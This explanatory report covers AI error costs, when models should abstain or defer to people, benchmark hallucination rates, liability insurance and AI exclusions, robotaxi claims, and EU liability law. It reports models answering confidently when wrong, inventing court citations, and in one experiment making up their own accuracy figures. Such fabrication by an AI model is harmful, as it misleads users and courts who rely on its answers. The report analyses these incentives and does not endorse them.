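DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move the thresholds, by telling the models that an error costs four times as much as asking and by letting them reason for longer. This is how often two of the models made the cheaper choice:

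| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Told the costs | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Further training worked better still. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, it chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as asking. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, typically 75% to 85%, because the training hadn't taught it how often it is right.

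In the model from *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent should ask for help more readily early in a long task than later on, because handing the task over early saves the agent the work of finishing it.

### Checking every answer

A user who can't tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones has to either trust them all or check them all. Suppose looking something up costs $1 of the user's time, acting on a wrong answer costs $10, and the questions are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience. Trusting Fable on 100 questions costs $129, which is $120 for the 12 wrong answers and $9 for looking up the 9 questions it doesn't answer. Looking up all 100 would cost only $100, so the model saves the user nothing. Trusting Argon costs about $71, even though the user has to look up half the answers. If a wrong answer costs only $2, Fable is cheaper, at $33 compared with $54 for Argon.

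On a fixed subscription, the developer collects the same fee in every case. Courts have ordered lawyers to pay for the errors. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites a public tracker that had counted 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026. In one, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases.

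### Do buyers prefer confident answers?

A developer that cares only about satisfied customers may still want its model to guess, because users notice every "I don't know" but not every error. Suppose a right answer gains the developer one unit of goodwill and a wrong answer loses it nine if the user notices. If users notice every error, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident. If they notice one error in five and take the other four for right answers, each error loses one unit on average, and the developer's best threshold drops to 50%.

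Experiments give this some support. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the human ratings used to train models and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with phrases like the one in the title, people trusted it less and agreed with it less often, but got more questions right. Neither study measured what people would buy or keep paying for, and a firm that tracks its employees' mistakes might judge differently from someone rating a single answer.

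Developers seem to think some buyers care about reliability. On the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 50% and 15% for its successor, which therefore gave four fewer right answers and about 33 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September.

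OpenAI also advertised its own hallucination rate when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) found that the figure on the launch page changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis measure hallucination differently, so their rates can't be compared, but OpenAI evidently expected readers to look at its figure.

The clearest sign of demand from businesses comes from law. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A model therefore does better by leaving out a doubtful citation than by including it and risking the credit for the whole document.

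Other evidence points the other way. Many buyers of customer-service agents pay per resolved case, which rewards answering. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its hallucination rate was 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the test. List prices don't show a premium for abstaining either. Google's standard price for Carbon and Argon is $4 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $20 per million of output, half of what OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra. But the models differ in so many other ways that the price gap is weak evidence of what buyers would pay for fewer guesses.

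## How insurers price the errors that remain

Someone may claim compensation when software makes a mistake that no person reviews or that a reviewer misses. A firm with liability insurance pays a premium, and its insurer covers most of that loss. The way the insurer sets the premium determines whether the firm still has a reason to send doubtful cases to people.

### What a premium rewards

A premium is the loss the insurer expects to pay, plus a loading for its expenses, its profit and the risk that its estimate is wrong. With a 30% loading, cover for $100 of expected loss costs $130.

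Take a company that handles suitcase claims for travel insurers and has bought liability insurance against its own mistakes. As before, a review costs $5, a wrong decision costs $200 and reviewers err 1% of the time. Each year the company's software decides 50,000 claims that have a 4% chance of error, and the company is considering sending them to reviewers:

| | Software decides | Reviewers decide |
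|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 2,000 | 500 |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $250,000 |
| Premium if the insurer sees the change | $520,000 | $130,000 |
| Premium if it doesn't | $520,000 | $520,000 |

The reviews cost $250,000 and avoid $300,000 of losses. If the insurer can observe the confidence threshold, it cuts the premium by $390,000, and the company gains $140,000 overall. If it can't, the premium stays the same, the company loses the $250,000 it spent on reviews, and the insurer keeps the $300,000. Insurance rewards deferral only when the insurer can observe it and reflects it in the premium. Otherwise insurance creates moral hazard, a client's tendency to take less care once somebody else pays for the harm.

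(A fully informed insurer slightly overdoes the reward. Each dollar of avoided loss saves the company $1.30, so its cutoff falls to 2.9%, compared with 4% when the $1 cost of waiting also counts.)

An insurer that can't see the threshold can use a deductible. If the company pays the first $500,000 of losses each year, it keeps nearly all of the $300,000 saving. This works for small, frequent errors, which a company has little reason to insure anyway, but not for a rare loss far above the deductible.

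The insurer can also look at past claims. It typically bases the next premium on a weighted average of the client's own record and the records of similar clients. The weight on the client's own record is called credibility. In the example, reviewing saves the client money only if that weight is above 64%, which is $250,000 divided by $390,000. With two thousand errors a year, the insurer would soon learn a good deal about the client. It would learn more slowly if errors were rare. Suppose each error cost $200,000, with two expected a year without reviews and one every two years with them. A company that reviewed nothing would still have a 14% chance of a year without claims, and one that reviewed everything would have a 39% chance of at least one claim in a year.

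### Excluding AI losses

Until recently, most liability policies did not mention AI, so they could cover its errors by default. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) reports that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons and the law firm Fenwick both compare its end to what happened with hacking 20 years ago, when insurers excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies and then sold separate cover for them.

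In January 2026 Verisk, whose subsidiary ISO writes the standard forms that many US insurers use, introduced three generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products and completed work.

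The forms define generative AI as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A chatbot plainly fits this definition, but courts may have to decide whether software that only scores insurance claims creates a "response".

General liability insurance never covered many of the losses in earlier sections. A wrongly refused claim or Air Canada's bad advice costs someone money without injuring anyone or damaging property, so it would normally fall under professional liability insurance. For these losses, the exclusion by W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, matters more. It removes cover for using or developing AI from professional, directors' and fiduciary policies, and applies even if a client fails to notice that a third party's content came from AI. *The Insurability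 Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AI exclusions filed by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial and others.

An insurer may file an exclusion without using it. In July, Verisk's Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found most insurers still silent on AI in September, and *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies in November. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption. But she told Insurance Journal that broad exclusions make a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead.

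Human review may not restore coverage. Verisk's descriptions include no exception for output a person has checked, and a court that reads "arising out of" broadly could apply the exclusion to an AI error a reviewer approved.

An exclusion can improve a firm's incentives because the firm bears the loss itself. It has more reason to defer than an insured firm whose insurer can't see its threshold for deferring. This holds only if the firm has enough assets to pay for the harm it causes.

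### Cover written for AI

A small market sells the cover that others are removing. Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions using mostly public materials, so the table shows what insurers advertise, which may differ from what a policy pays:

| Cover | What triggers payment | Limit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure, since 2018 | The client's AI falls short of the performance the client guaranteed to its customers | Set for each guarantee | Based on volume of use |
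| Armilla, with Chaucer and other insurers, since April 2025 | Liability for a model's errors or an agent's failures, including hallucinations | $25 million | Not public |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), since July 2025 | An agent's hallucination, infringement of intellectual property or data leak | $50 million | Not public |

Even for aiSure, only the basis of the price seems to be public. None of the three appears to say whether a client pays less if its software passes doubtful cases to people. AIUC ties its cover to an audit, which lets it examine how a client handles such cases. But an audit only describes the system at the time it is done, and a client can change a confidence threshold afterward.

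A performance guarantee can reward a vendor for deferring cases if it counts only the cases the software decides. Suppose a vendor guarantees an error rate of no more than 5% on those cases. If the software decides 1,000 cases and gets 60 wrong, its error rate is 6% and the guarantee pays out. If it instead defers the 200 most doubtful cases, which contain 30 of the errors, its error rate on the remaining 800 is 3.75%. The guarantee then does not pay out, and the customer has paid $1,000 to have the 200 deferred cases reviewed.

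When a reviewer approves an AI system's wrong answer, a professional liability insurer whose policy excludes AI can blame the software, and an AI insurer can blame the reviewer. Leung and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether AI caused a loss, was the tool that produced it or was merely part of the background. Human review makes this harder to settle.

### One fault, a thousand claims

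Insurance depends on clients having their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, its payouts will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years.

Suppose all the firms use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault that hits them all at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, or $10,000 per firm, but it comes as a $1 billion loss once a century. If keeping money available costs the insurer 8% a year, a $20 million reserve adds $1,600 to each firm's premium, while a $1 billion reserve adds $80,000.

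Real portfolios fall between the two cases, but many companies rely on models from the same few developers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, whom Leung and colleagues cite, argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that spreads to many clients. An error can also repeat within one firm. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated vision system that passes a whole production run of faulty goods before anyone notices.

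Deferral is a weak defence against a fault in a model that many firms share. If the model is confidently wrong, it does not pass its errors to reviewers. If it becomes unsure of everything, a thousand firms using it need extra reviewers on the same day, much as Waymo's cars all needed assistants in the blackout. Checking a random sample of confident decisions would be more likely to expose confident errors.

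Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that covers losses that build up across many clients. They consider industry pools, a government backstop like the one for terrorism in the US, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined event occurs. The bonds lack a suitable trigger, because a long outage at a model provider may cause few insured losses while a subtle error causes many. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start by capping what they will pay for any one provider's failure.

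### What motor claims show

Motor insurance offers the best data, because people file claims after crashes and operators can count miles. In December 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo published a study of claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports the totals as nine property damage claims and two injury claims. These were 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90% (Waymo, 2024).

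Waymo employees co-wrote the study, which is a reason for some caution, but the claims came from outsiders who had every reason to file them. The gap is also too large to be luck. Two injury claims are consistent with a true average anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 over that distance, and even seven is 70% below the human figure. But two claims are very few for an insurer to base a price on, because that range is so wide.

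Later crash studies had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which crashes between vehicles at intersections fell most, and notes that such studies are possible only for operators that publish their mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, also found Waymo's cars safer than human drivers (Jergler, 2026, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*). However, the institute considers the data promising but narrow (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). NAMIC, an association of mutual insurers, says insurers still need credible figures on the frequency, severity and causes of losses before they price automated miles differently.

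Jang shows why that is hard even with far more data. The study uses 648 crashes that Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator over an estimated 116 million miles. These reports count crashes regardless of fault and are more than ten times as frequent as liability claims. The standard formula gives a city's own record a weight of only 12% in Austin and 46% in Phoenix. Austin had 10.2 crashes per million miles and the four cities together had 5.6, so the formula estimates Austin's rate at 6.1. With weights like these, the company in the first example would receive between $45,000 and $177,000 of its $390,000 premium cut, less than it spent on reviews.

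The standard formula also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but each software release can change it. If a release makes a car ask for help less often, the insurer's long record may no longer apply. Predictions for new cities are even less certain. For Miami, Jang's model gives a 95% range of 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. Its central estimate of 0.7 is lower than the rate in any of the four cities, so an insurer would be wise not to rely on it.

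Insurers also worry about the size of the awards. An underwriter warned in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi liability losses in US courts. One verdict the size of the $243 million award in Benavides v. Tesla, spread over Waymo's first 200 million miles, would cost $1.21 a mile, about 20 times the estimated cost of remote assistance. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that insurers are starting to price robotaxi cover by distance.

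Claims data also omit most delays. A Waymo that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without touching anything may never produce a liability claim. An insurer that prices only claims would therefore have no objection to a car stopping to request human help when its software is uncertain.

### Half price for automated miles

The insurer Lemonade cuts its rate by about half for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving on, although the driver must still supervise it. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reports that sales were to begin in Arizona in January and Oregon in February. Tesla supplies data from the car so Lemonade can tell which miles the software drove, and Lemonade's models also account for the software version, according to Claims Journal (2026). Lemonade has promised lower prices as the software gets safer.

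Lemonade halves its mileage charge for miles the Tesla system drives, which is close to what the observant insurer does in the first example, but it is hard to judge whether half is the right discount. InsideEVs found it unclear what data Lemonade relied on. Tesla's own insurance business offers at most 10% off, to drivers who use the system more than half the time, according to Carscoops. A Lemonade customer who uses it for 60% of their miles would save 30% of the mileage charge. Drivers also tend to switch such systems off in bad weather or at confusing junctions, so the software drives the easier miles and would have fewer crashes per mile even if it were no safer than its driver.

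The discount slightly discourages deferral. Per-mile rates are typically a few cents, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If the full rate is 6 cents, a driver who takes over for one difficult mile pays 3 cents more. Drivers are unlikely to risk a crash to save 3 cents, but a better-designed price would not charge them for taking control when the car needs them to.

### Software errors under EU law

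The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly covers software and AI systems, and makes their manufacturers liable without proof of negligence when a defect kills or injures someone, damages private property or destroys private data. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects introduced by updates they control.

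This doesn't cover every error, because the victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. An occasional mistake may not be enough. A court could well ask whether the software should have passed the case to a person. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include confidence scores, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

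The directive also bars a manufacturer from paying the victim less because a third party was partly at fault. In the Florida case, Tesla owed a third of the compensatory damages because the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Under the directive, a manufacturer whose product was defective would owe an injured bystander full compensation and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. The same would hold if a careless remote assistant had approved the car's mistake. This gives the manufacturer a reason to care about the people its software defers to.

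Insurers will have to cover some of the errors that remain. Browning (2026), in *Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout*, reports that Waymo and Allianz are developing product liability cover alongside fleet and general liability insurance, starting in Germany.

The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly refused suitcase claim or a bad answer about a refund. National law governs these losses, and the proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped some victims. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, including companies that only used them. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output, but the victim would still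 have had to establish the fault.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some scholars expect insurers to do part of a regulator's work, because an insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that buying insurance makes a firm less careful, so harm falls only if the insurer more than offsets this moral hazard through deductibles, inspections, risk-based prices, safety conditions and refusals to pay. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but the article also cites insurers that underpriced risk to win business and others that encouraged clients to treat compliance as a formality or hide information.

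Trout thinks insurers have the most potential as regulators of risks that could cause catastrophic harm to outsiders. He sees much less potential for small risks and accidents that harm a product's own customers, where the market already punishes carelessness. By that reasoning, insurers would add little to the oversight of suitcase refunds and more to that of driverless cars. Trout thinks insurers are unlikely to become effective regulators of the most advanced AI developers by default. The article proposes legally requiring these developers to insure against catastrophic harm, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own together.

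The evidence so far gives that caution some support. Many insurers have responded to AI by preparing to exclude it, which takes less effort than inspecting a client's software. Exclusion may lead to something better, as it did with hacking. But the insurers that do sell cover have little data for pricing it. None of the AI insurance products that Leung and colleagues studied has a published loss history of the kind actuaries use. In a companion study, the group found seven products that cover model drift (the decay of a model's accuracy as conditions change) and no recorded incidents of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. The broker Gallagher counted a 978% rise in AI lawsuits between 2021 and 2025, but the largest categories it reported were patents, copyright and privacy, which are little help in estimating how often an AI decides a case wrongly.

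Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, comes closest to being an insurer that monitors deferral. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that it wants to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. Harbor would help set the threshold for deferral, so it would not have to guess it. But an insurer in that position bears the loss from errors, while the client pays the employees who handle blocked cases and the client's customers wait. In the suitcase example, a party in that position defers every claim with more than a 1% chance of error, although the right cutoff is 4%. Clients could push back by moving to an insurer that blocks less, provided they can tell which blocked decisions were wrong.
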